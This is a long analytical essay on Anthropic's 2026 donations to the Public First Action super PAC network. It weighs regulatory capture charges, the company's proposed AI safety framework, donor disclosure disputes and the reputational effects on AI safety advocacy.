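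But the network had other money and spent it. In the same month, Carson said in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so if Carson's figure was right, at least $30 million must have come from other donors. By late June, the network's super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by Michigan Public. Most of that money supported Bores, who narrowly lost.

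Supporters think this spending scared Leading the Future more than Bores' defeat scared legislators. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and that politicians no longer seemed afraid of it. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory." A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate the same way.

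Calvin and Carson had an obvious interest in describing the loss this way, and Kovacevich dismissed it as spin. Leading the Future had other reasons to avoid repeating the attack. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, so the $8 million had done little for the industry's agenda. By June, the White House and OpenAI had also moved toward supporting more regulation.

Leading the Future kept spending, and its total reached at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. In a memo written after the election, the Public First network warned that Leading the Future still had $30 million, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Public First's money may have made large attacks on individual candidates less attractive, but it did not remove the threat.

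Transformer was therefore too pessimistic about the network, but partly right about Anthropic's gift. Other donors paid for the response to Leading the Future's ads. Anthropic contributed to deterrence indirectly, by attracting those donors or freeing up their money for elections. Its July gift avoided the original problem because Anthropic announced the restriction along with the money.

### Whether anyone else could have paid

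Supporters of regulation had little time to build a fund before the next election. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and the first primaries came a little over six months later. AI safety advocates also had few political organizations. Astral Codex Ten attributes this partly to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose associates had led an earlier effort. Most of that effort disappeared when FTX collapsed, and the scandal made later efforts harder.

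The same essay estimated that a thousand committed individuals could raise $7 million for candidates by giving $7,000 each. But organizing that many donors takes time, and Anthropic gave almost three times as much in a single day.

But donors other than Anthropic supplied about three quarters of what Public First Action had raised by the end of June. According to Axios, the group's organizers attributed that month's surge in donations to a backlash against industry spending on campaigns. Because of the restriction on Anthropic's gifts, other donors had to pay for all the network's federal election work.

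People outside the AI industry can also spend at this scale. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher in the race against Bores, according to Fortune. But too few rich donors cared enough about AI regulation to pay for it.

Few such donors appear in the public records. Individuals had given the Public First super PAC about $3.9 million by the end of September, and 87 percent of that came from AI lab employees. Transformer lists only two other individual donors, Cohen, who gave $500,000, and an employee of the radio company iHeartMedia, who gave $150. At Jobs and Democracy PAC, the largest named gift from someone not listed as a lab employee was $75,000 from Girish Sastry, whom Transformer lists as self-employed. Outside the network, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million supporting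 Bores, according to Michigan Public.

These named gifts are small next to the roughly $60 million that Public First Action raised by June from donors it won't identify. The network could have fought the election without Anthropic if that money came from people with no ties to AI companies. But if the donors got rich from AI companies, refusing Anthropic's corporate money would not have made the network independent of the industry. In a post, danieleth expected early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI to be among the potential donors, but the public can't check whether they gave.

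Supporters can reply that some of these donors may have given because Anthropic did, so the later donations don't prove that its money was unnecessary. Still, the claim that few others could have acted at this scale looks weak, because most of the money came from others. Anthropic can more plausibly claim that it was the only large donor willing to give openly. Its openness let reporters and opponents examine at least one donor's motives.

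### A company asking for scrutiny of itself

People usually find a speaker more credible when the speaker stands to lose from being believed. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a proposed safety rule is needed. A company that would profit from the rule would endorse it whether or not it was needed, so its endorsement shouldn't change her estimate. A company that would lose money from the rule might endorse it 40 percent of the time if it was needed, but only 5 percent of the time if it wasn't. An endorsement from that company should raise her estimate to about 89 percent.

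Anthropic describes itself as this second kind of company. In a February post, it denied that the policies were for its own benefit and said that they would bring "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." In July, it went further and wanted governments to check developers' safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. A government with that power could stop Anthropic from selling its most advanced product.

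The argument works only if the rules would leave Anthropic worse off overall. An expensive rule can still benefit a company if it costs competitors more, or if the likely alternative is a stricter rule. Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic's proposals would help its business. A senator who agrees with those critics should stop treating the endorsement as evidence and go back to 50 percent.

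Supporters can answer that other AI companies did not seem to think such rules would benefit them. In February, Birnbaum reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state AI safety laws. If the rules were an easy way for large developers to protect themselves, OpenAI should have wanted them too. But this argument weakened as OpenAI began supporting some state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of advanced models. OpenAI may have become more worried about the risks or decided that the rules would suit a company of its size.

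Whether the argument holds also depends on the proposal. In the same July post, Anthropic called for tighter export controls on chips and for measures against "distillation attacks," in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Both would hold back Anthropic's competitors, so its support for them is not a statement against its interest, though they may still be good policies.

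The size of the donation also doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose from regulation. A company might spend $40 million supporting rules because it believes they are necessary, or because it expects to earn more than that from them. The sum was also small for a company that had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation.

Even if the rules would cost Anthropic a lot, its credibility helps only with people who know that Anthropic is asking for them. Legislators who meet its lobbyists know this, but voters who see a Public First ad may not, and the ad may not mention AI at all. Credibility is therefore a better reason for Anthropic to campaign for regulation under its own name than to pay another group to do it.

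## The charge that the money buys rules that favour Anthropic

Anthropic's critics think the company is campaigning in its own interest. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, has argued since 2025 that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors. He thinks the company exaggerates the dangers of AI to win support for such regulation. If he is right, the $40 million helped pay for a campaign whose success would make Anthropic richer.

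What he describes is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes regulation for its own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes. In 40 years the board never approved a new major carrier, which suited the existing carriers.

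### What Sacks alleges

In October 2025, four months before Anthropic's first gift, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said its lobbying threatened American AI startups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site. He had earlier conceded that job losses and loss of control over AI were legitimate worries, but thought Anthropic exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. In an article reporting the first gift in February, Pigman repeated the October accusation, so it read as a comment on the donation.

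By August 2026, Sacks was attacking a plan for a federal AI watchdog modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a plan. Sacks said that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. He called it a "DMV for AI," after the state offices that issue driving licenses, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture."

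In a September essay, Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly on the most advanced models and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that if they demand their preferred regulations first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

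*Big Tech goes down with GOP*, a Politico newsletter by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues from the morning after the election, listed David Sacks as still worried about regulatory capture by the top AI companies. A few days later, in a podcast described in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve AI models and use it for censorship. In that scenario the government controls the AI companies, whereas in regulatory capture a company controls the regulator. The same agency could go wrong in either way, but lawmakers would need different safeguards against each.

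Leading the Future's side has also described the threat as people who would wreck the AI industry, rather than a company that wants to dominate it. Pigman reported that Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave to the network's Republican arm, told CNBC in November 2025 that "crazy populists" might be about to "break all of this."

Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups, and that some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. In May 2026, he persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have required an extended government review of AI models. Both he and Anthropic have a financial interest in AI policy, which is a reason to check his claims about startups and the company's claims about safety.

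He mostly attacked Anthropic's proposals and lobbying. To use those attacks as an argument against the donation, a critic also has to show that the rules would help Anthropic more than they hurt it, and that Public First Action is campaigning for them.

### How a costly rule can help a firm that has to obey it

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave the standard explanation in 1983, calling it "raising rivals' costs." A firm can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive if the rule hurts its competitors more. Competitors then raise their prices or leave the market, and the firm can charge more or win their customers. Suppose the rule costs the firm *C* a year but lets it charge Δ*p* more on each of the *q* units it sells a year. If its sales stay the same, the firm gains whenever Δ*p* × *q* is greater than *C*.

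Rules can favour a large developer most easily through fixed costs, because a small firm has less revenue to pay them from. Suppose an annual safety audit costs $20 million, whatever the size of the company. A developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on the audit. A developer with $100 million would spend 20 percent, so it shuts down. If half of its customers' spending moves to the large developer, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the large developer gains $30 million. After paying for its own audit, it is $10 million better off and has one fewer competitor.

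The result changes if the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The small developer stays in business, and the large one pays $20 million without gaining an advantage over it. But a company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million must start paying the $20 million, about 4 percent of its revenue. The exemption protects startups but still hinders companies that are about to become serious competitors.

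Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained the politics, also in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, while the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them. The two groups didn't need to conspire or even speak to each other.

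Applied to AI, Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory would cast safety advocates as the Baptists, who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and Anthropic as the bootlegger, who profited from them. Anthropic's defenders might say that the company sincerely supports regulation even though it sells AI. The theory doesn't show which description is right, because a company can both believe in a rule and profit from it. It also doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, since Sunday drinking might have been harmful even though bootleggers wanted the ban.

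### What Anthropic and Public First Action ask for

Anthropic published its most detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June (Anthropic 2026). It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen those risks. Anthropic stated its position on chip exports in the announcement of its second gift.

Public First Action has described its aims in broader terms. The encyclopedia article *Public First Action* lists transparency from the leading AI companies, export controls on advanced chips, and opposition to preemption. In February, Anthropic listed the same three priorities for the group, plus targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that the group was sending candidates a questionnaire that also covered child protection, effects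 on workers, national security and whistleblower protection.

In the table, "not specified" means that none of these accounts of the group's aims includes the measure.

| Measure | What Anthropic wants | Public First Action's position | Who would bear the cost | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Published safety plans, test results and twice-yearly risk reports; incident reports within 15 days | Supports transparency from leading developers | Large developers, especially those that publish little now | The public; developers that already publish most of this |
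| Size thresholds | Rules only for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Not specified | Developers above the thresholds or about to cross them | Small developers, which are exempt |
| Independent evaluation | At least one qualified outside evaluator | Not specified | Large developers | Evaluators; developers whose models do well |
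| Civil penalties | Fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue | Not specified | Companies that break the rules, with the largest paying most | Companies that comply |
| Power to block deployment | A legal way to stop models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe | Supports a "robust" federal framework, without this detail | Large developers with risky models | The public; competitors of a blocked developer |
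| Chip export controls | Tighter limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Supports controls on chips | Chip sellers and Chinese developers | American developers, including Anthropic |
| Limits on distillation | Monitoring, reporting and legal protection for sharing defenses | Not specified | Developers that train on competitors' outputs | Developers of leading models, including Anthropic |
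| Preemption | No override of state laws unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as Anthropic's | Opposes it unless Congress passes stronger safeguards | Developers that must follow several states' laws | States; companies that can afford the legal work |

Anthropic and the group it funded agree on general aims, but most of the measures for enforcing them appear only in Anthropic's proposal. Much of the evidence for this agreement comes from Anthropic, whose announcement contains the fullest list of shared priorities.

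The group also campaigns on subjects that Anthropic's framework leaves out. Its questionnaire covered children and jobs, and its first ad praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act. *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026) supports a legal "duty of care" that would make technology platforms liable for failing to take reasonable steps to protect young users. Carson wrote it as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, so it is better evidence of his views than of Public First Action's.

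To make the charge useful, critics have to name particular rules and the competitors they would hurt. If every rule that costs another company more than Anthropic counts as regulatory capture, nearly any position Anthropic took would count. Even support for child safety rules could, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, and the rules would probably cost it less than a company with a popular consumer chatbot.

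### Startups and size thresholds

Sacks's claim that Anthropic's lobbying threatens startups fits poorly with the thresholds Anthropic proposes. A startup with little revenue could spend $900 million a year on AI research and still be exempt. Anthropic said in February that it wasn't trying to hold back smaller developers and that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

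Townhall's opinion piece argues that if Congress bases a federal approval process on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." But under Anthropic's proposal, only companies that clear the threshold have to follow the rules. The piece makes a better argument that large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones. This would matter if Congress adopted the rules without exempting companies below the threshold.

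The exemption might also shrink. Anthropic says that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that adding a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. A small company with an unusually capable model could then lose its exemption. That would be reasonable on safety grounds, since a model can be dangerous even if it cost little to train, but it would also bring back the fixed-cost problem.

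Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on large developers, so by itself it would cover more models. But the revenue and spending test exempts smaller companies, so the rule would apply only to Anthropic, its large competitors, and the few well-funded companies trying to join them.

### Large competitors and open models

The cost of audits won't drive Meta out of the market. Townhall itself puts the company's profit last year at more than $60 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI have been losing money. If the rules favour Anthropic over companies of that size, the reason must be something other than compliance costs.

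The rules might favour Anthropic because it already does much of what it wants the law to require. It publishes safety plans, risk reports and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. A competitor that publishes less would have to hire people and change how it releases products. The advantage is real but probably temporary, since a company with Meta's resources could catch up quickly.

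The charge is more serious when it concerns open models. Meta has released models that anyone can download and run, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude on computers it controls. Anthropic's framework suggests that, in extreme cases, an agency could restrict access to a model already in use. A developer that controls its model can comply, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator might therefore block the open release of a model that it would have allowed as a closed one.

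The framework says that regulators should hold equally capable models to the same standards. Those standards could still be much harder for open models to meet. Whether this would be unfair depends on how dangerous open models are, which can't be judged from Anthropic's profits.

Delay could also help the leading companies, as Sacks suggests with his DMV comparison. But it would protect Anthropic's lead only from companies large enough to need approval too. Townhall estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If approval took three months, a competitor that also needed it would stay four months behind Anthropic, while an exempt competitor would be only one month behind.

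Anthropic's framework doesn't include such a queue. An agency would look for specific violations, such as a missing risk report, a poorly qualified evaluator or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Sacks's August criticism was about the FINRA plan, which he said would involve testing and approval before release. He said Google DeepMind's leader also supported that plan. A rule that Google supports is unlikely to favor Anthropic over Google, although it could favor both over everyone else.

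The Hindustan Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by speaking to Trump against it. The capture theory would predict such opposition from competitors who expected to lose, but companies also tend to oppose new regulators that would treat everyone equally.

### Evaluators, liability and the government's existing power

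Sacks also objected to who would do the evaluating. Amodei's essay named METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, as the kind of group that should work inside AI companies. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." A friendly evaluator could make the rules less burdensome for Anthropic than for its competitors.

Anthropic's framework contains some protection against conflicts of interest among evaluators. An evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and government agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Evaluators might have to disclose their funding, and former employees might have to wait before moving between developers and evaluators. But a disclosure rule would still let an evaluator accept a grant from an Anthropic investor, and many of these protections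 are only suggestions. The objection has some force on this point, though a law could fix the problem with stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

The charge is much weaker on liability. Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability," meaning that a company could defend itself against a lawsuit by citing its government approval. Townhall complains that Amodei's essay never mentions liability. But Anthropic wrote in June that following the federal rules should not give a company immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption in its favor under state law. It also wanted people to keep their right to sue in state courts.

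Protection from lawsuits would be very valuable to a company whose products might enable a catastrophe, and the framework was an obvious place to ask for it. Anthropic did ask for narrower legal protections, including safe harbors for sharing information about attacks and antitrust exemptions for sharing intelligence on biological threats, but neither would protect it from lawsuits by customers or victims.

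Anthropic has a selfish reason to want a law on blocking models, but it has little to do with competitors. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Freedom Bunker, the company blocked everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship, and it says it had about 90 minutes' warning. The administration lifted the controls a few weeks later.

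The government had already shown that it could take Anthropic's products off the market with very little process. Anthropic's framework proposes that the agency should have to go to court first, that it should act only on listed violations, and that developers should have a fast way to appeal. A law with those protections could leave Anthropic safer from the government than it was in June. That is a private benefit, but every other large developer would get it too.

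### Chips and distillation

Export controls and limits on distillation fit the charge best. Distillation lets a competitor copy some of the results of expensive research at a fraction of the price. Anthropic's framework would have developers monitor for it and report it to the government and each other. These duties would cost Anthropic little and would benefit the companies whose models are worth copying.

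Chip controls also help American developers by making it harder for Chinese companies to train competing models, and they may leave more chips for American buyers. Nvidia would lose sales, which makes Huang's opposition to AI regulation easier to understand. Anthropic supports the controls on national security grounds, as do many people with no stake in an AI company, so the commercial benefit doesn't show that its argument is insincere.

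Public First Action supports chip controls but had no reported position on distillation. Distillation would have been an obvious item to include if Anthropic had written the group's agenda to suit its business, so the omission is some evidence that it did not. However, the group may have considered distillation part of national security.

### Which came first

Anthropic proposed transparency rules in July 2025, before Public First Action launched. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes a plan that would require companies to publish safety plans and system cards, and would penalise those that lied about following their plans. This plan was milder than the 2026 framework. Anthropic later asked for a power to block models.

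Public First's founders stated their purpose before Anthropic gave them anything. Institute for Family Studies' *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put the brakes on AI*, which carries a National Review report, says they wanted to promote AI safeguards and counter the industry's $100 million in political spending. Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists "avoiding regulatory capture" among its ten principles. It doesn't name Anthropic among its supporters and says it operates independently of its donors.

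But Anthropic may have been involved before the first gift. According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in September 2025 that the company was "actively working" on a super PAC strategy. Public First launched later that year. Clark's remark doesn't show that Anthropic had anything to do with the launch, but it means that the date of the first gift can't establish who influenced whom. The timing of the questionnaire is also inconclusive. Axios reported on it the day after Anthropic announced its gift, so the group had probably written it before the money arrived, but the two sides could have been talking for months.

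Even a perfect match between a donor's aims and a group's aims wouldn't show that the money influenced the group, because donors choose groups that already agree with them. Suppose a company looks at ten advocacy groups and gives money to one that shares its views. The company and the group will agree, although the money changed nobody's mind. An outsider would see the same agreement if the company had chosen a group at random and told it what to say.

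This defends the group better than it defends the donor. Public First Action could be sincere and completely independent and still be useful to a company seeking regulatory capture. If the rules would enrich Anthropic, the company could benefit simply by giving the group a larger audience. In July, for example, Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's restricted money could pay for that kind of work, though nobody has said that it did.

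Showing influence would require evidence of what the group would have done without the money. The gift agreement could show whether Anthropic had a right to approve campaigns or withhold later payments. Emails and early drafts of the questionnaire could show whether Anthropic's staff suggested changes and whether the group accepted them. It would also help to compare groups that take AI company money with similar groups that don't, especially on their positions on proposals that Anthropic opposes and their willingness to criticize Anthropic.

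Some of this evidence may appear in public when Congress takes up AI bills in 2027. If Public First Action starts campaigning against distillation, which Anthropic emphasized in its July announcement, it would be more reasonable to suspect the donor's influence. That suspicion should weaken if the group supports a bill that would cost Anthropic more than its competitors. The most informative case would be a bill that the group supported before February 2026 and Anthropic later opposed.

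## The case for keeping safety advocacy separate from lab money

Some people who want strict rules for AI, or less money in elections, would have preferred Anthropic to keep its $40 million, even if they believe the company means well and its proposals are good. Campaign finance reformers dislike having a few AI fortunes fund so much of the debate, whichever side the money supports. Transformer complained that a group demanding transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors. Some safety advocates and progressives fear that the public will see the whole movement as an arm of one company.

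The complaints need different remedies. Publishing Public First Action's donor list would resolve most of Transformer's complaint. It would not address the reformers' complaint, and its effect on the movement's reputation would depend on who the donors were.

### A few fortunes and everybody else

In its September 2026 study, Campaign Legal Center compared the AI industry to oil and pharmaceutical companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. Money can determine who can run for office and who wins a close race. The winners then vote on bills that matter to the donors, while lobbyists continue to press them. The group fears that the companies' priorities will crowd other people's concerns out of the discussion.

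Data centers show how this could happen even though the two networks disagree. The study cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Leading the Future's newest arm has run ads for candidates who support data centers, while Public First Action's reported aims don't mention data centers. A candidate could spend months answering both networks' questions about preemption while neither network pays to raise the issue that most angers her constituents.

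The study's account of what the money can pay for is less careful. If its $180 million total for electing friendly candidates includes Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth of the total could not be used for that purpose. A reformer could fairly reply that spending $40 million on public education also shapes what politicians talk about and can free up other donors' money for elections, but that is a different complaint from the study's.

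Scripps News also overstated Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding, reporting that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. It apparently compared Anthropic's total after the July gift with the group's total from June.

In the same report, Tiffany Muller, president of the reform group End Citizens United, said of the AI companies, "we have just never seen the kind of spending on this scale." Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center was harsher, but he was speaking about Leading the Future in particular, whose spending he expected to "pay off once the new Congress takes office." Craig Holman of Public Citizen had a narrower complaint about Anthropic's possible donation, that the FEC seldom acts when a government contractor's money reaches a super PAC indirectly.

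Public First Action responds to the reformers by presenting itself as their ally. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told The New Republic that the subject was too important to "let a few billionaires decide the future of AI in our country." This is less convincing because the group's largest known donor is a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, and the public can't check how many of its other donors are billionaires.

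Public opinion gives the group a better defense. The New Republic cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, so money spent supporting regulation arguably amplifies what voters already think. The reformers' worry still applies, because voters didn't choose the donor, can't hold it to any commitment, and would have no say if Anthropic's interests changed and it moved its money.

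Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure, stronger enforcement of the rules that keep super PACs separate from candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending. Public First Action can't strengthen enforcement or end unlimited spending by refusing a donation. If it returned Anthropic's money, Leading the Future would still have its own funding. Abigail Bellows of the reform group Common Cause told The New Republic that anger about data centers and "AI overreach" would help drive the next round of campaign finance reform. If she is right, spending by both networks may help bring about the limits reformers want.

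### The donors behind $5.5 million

Transformer complained in April 2026 that at least $5.5 million of Public First Action's money must have come from donors whose names the public didn't know. The nonprofit had sent at least that much to its super PACs, which exist to influence elections. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose gift could not pay for election work.

Public First Action declined, as a general policy, to comment on its donors, but Rivera-Rodriguez said the group was speaking up for the public in "an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy." Michael Cohen, who gave to the network's lead super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard." Transformer agreed that the practice is not uncommon in Washington, but Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit it looked at that was passing money to super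 PACs at the time.

The sum has since grown much larger. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June. By the end of September, its transfers to all three super PACs had reached about $24.3 million. Anthropic restricted its second gift too, so by Transformer's reasoning, at least $24.3 million of election money has now come from donors the public can't identify.

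This assumes that Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms. If it didn't, that would be a more serious problem than its secrecy, and some of the $24.3 million could be Anthropic's, which would make the unnamed donors' share smaller.

Transformer conceded that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Disclosure by AI developers lets outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, while disclosure by political groups helps prevent corruption. A group can want the first without having promised the second. But in both cases, a powerful organization asks the public to trust what it can't inspect, and Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue.

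Some donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an engineer who could worry about her job at a company that opposes regulation. But employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have given to the network's super PACs under their own names, so the risk doesn't stop everyone. Fear of an employer also wouldn't explain a secret gift from a company or a wealthy investor.

Voters need the names mainly to find out whether the unidentified donors have a stake in the rules. If $10 million of the $24.3 million came from retired software engineers with no AI holdings, publishing that fact would help Public First Action a great deal. If the $10 million came from an early investor in Anthropic, voters would have reason to discount the ads and would also learn that Anthropic's restriction had kept the company's money out of elections but not its shareholders' money.

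### What Leading the Future discloses

Transformer found that Leading the Future did better on donor disclosure because its super PACs name their donors in FEC filings. Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors, but it isn't the network's main channel for election money.

The donor names in those filings can still be misleading. Greg Brockman and his wife gave in a "personal capacity," which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer also pointed out that Perplexity, a government contractor, gave its $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

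Leading the Future's two party arms, Think Big and American Mission, face a more serious accusation. In a complaint filed with the FEC in May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged that they had hidden which companies they were paying. Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had reported paying 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

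Both companies were new. They were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no websites. According to the complaint, no other federal committee had paid Summit Ridge, and its only other political client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future funded. American Mission nevertheless reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and even banking fees.

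A super PAC may hire a real firm that hires others, but Campaign Legal Center argues that these two companies did no work of their own and existed to pass money along. If so, the super PACs had to report the companies that actually made and placed the ads. The allegation is unproven, but the circumstantial evidence is fairly strong, since a month-old company with no public presence is unlikely to have built all those services for one client.

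Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons for hiding the payees. Firms may not want the public to know that they work for opponents of AI regulation. Political consultants also tend to serve only one party, and politicians might punish those who work for a network that supports both. Hiding payees also makes enforcement harder, because FEC rules treat a vendor shared by a super PAC and a candidate as a possible route for illegal coordination, and outsiders can't look for shared vendors without knowing who the vendors are.

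The complaint appears to count the same $50 million twice. It lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $50 million from their firm, but the filings attribute the firm's gifts to its founders. This error doesn't affect the evidence about payees.

Each network hides something that the other discloses more fully. Voters can see who paid for most of Leading the Future's ads, but if the allegation is right, they can't see who made them. They can't see who paid for most of Public First's ads. The donor matters more to somebody deciding how far to trust an ad, and the pro-regulation side discloses less about its donors.

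### One company's reputation

The fear that Anthropic's reputation will attach to everyone who worries about AI has some basis in how opponents already argue. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner in September, that allies of the company back organizations that warn about AI. The quotation marks around "independent" imply that the groups are not independent, and the word "allies" extends the accusation to people who don't work for Anthropic.

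Townhall traced funding links around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives." It reported that the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people who run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon also held a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic. Townhall concluded that "the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated."

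Tallinn and Moskovitz's foundation were paying for AI safety work before Anthropic was founded in 2021. The simpler explanation is that the same concern probably led them to fund safety groups and to invest in a company that promised to be careful. They are also only two of Anthropic's investors, so it is wrong to call them "the people who own Anthropic." Still, they now have a large financial interest in the company, and the groups they support are funded by people with that interest, even though it came later.

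Even though Coxon was attacking Anthropic, his former employer, Townhall treated his warning as part of a campaign that would benefit the company. On the left, The New Republic wondered whether the announcement was a cry for help, a personal-branding stunt or a "marketing gimmick." If people interpret even an attack on Anthropic as publicity for it, safety advocates may have few ways left to prove their independence.

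Townhall and the other article could have made the same arguments without Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action. The gift does make the arguments much easier to follow, because a reader has to trace several steps from Coxon's scholarship to Anthropic's shares, but only one from Anthropic to Public First Action.

Anthropic's money can also turn the company's opponents against the groups it funds. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the second gift could revive the company's feud with the White House. In the same month, Public First Action announced its $15 million campaign to win over conservatives. Republicans who might have accepted an argument about child safety or national security could now reject it as coming from a company their president was fighting.

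Brad Carson runs Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic, and is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Even if the second group is as independent of its donors as it says, opponents can point to his leadership of both to tie it to Anthropic's money.

The overlap could also affect actual independence. A leader who depends on a donor in one job may hesitate to criticize that donor in the other. There is no public evidence that Carson has held back criticism for this reason, but keeping the money in a separate bank account doesn't rule it out.

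Some people in the safety community distrust Anthropic for reasons largely unrelated to Republican attacks. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a post that accuses the company of working to weaken California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act while claiming to support strong oversight. The post also accuses it of quietly loosening its own safety policy. Anthropic describes its record differently and said in July that it had supported new transparency laws in several states.

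Advocates who believe the accusations would see Anthropic's money as a reason to doubt that Public First Action will push for the toughest rules. The network's spending that spring is evidence against this, since it spent more supporting Alex Bores, who fought for a tougher RAISE Act, than any other candidate. But Anthropic's employees also supported Bores, so his case doesn't show what the group would do if the people around its largest known donor disagreed with it.

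Other critics on the pro-regulation side object to Public First Action's political choices rather than its funding from Anthropic. A reader replying to Transformer's article complained that the group was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" and alienating potential allies on the left by entering contentious primaries.

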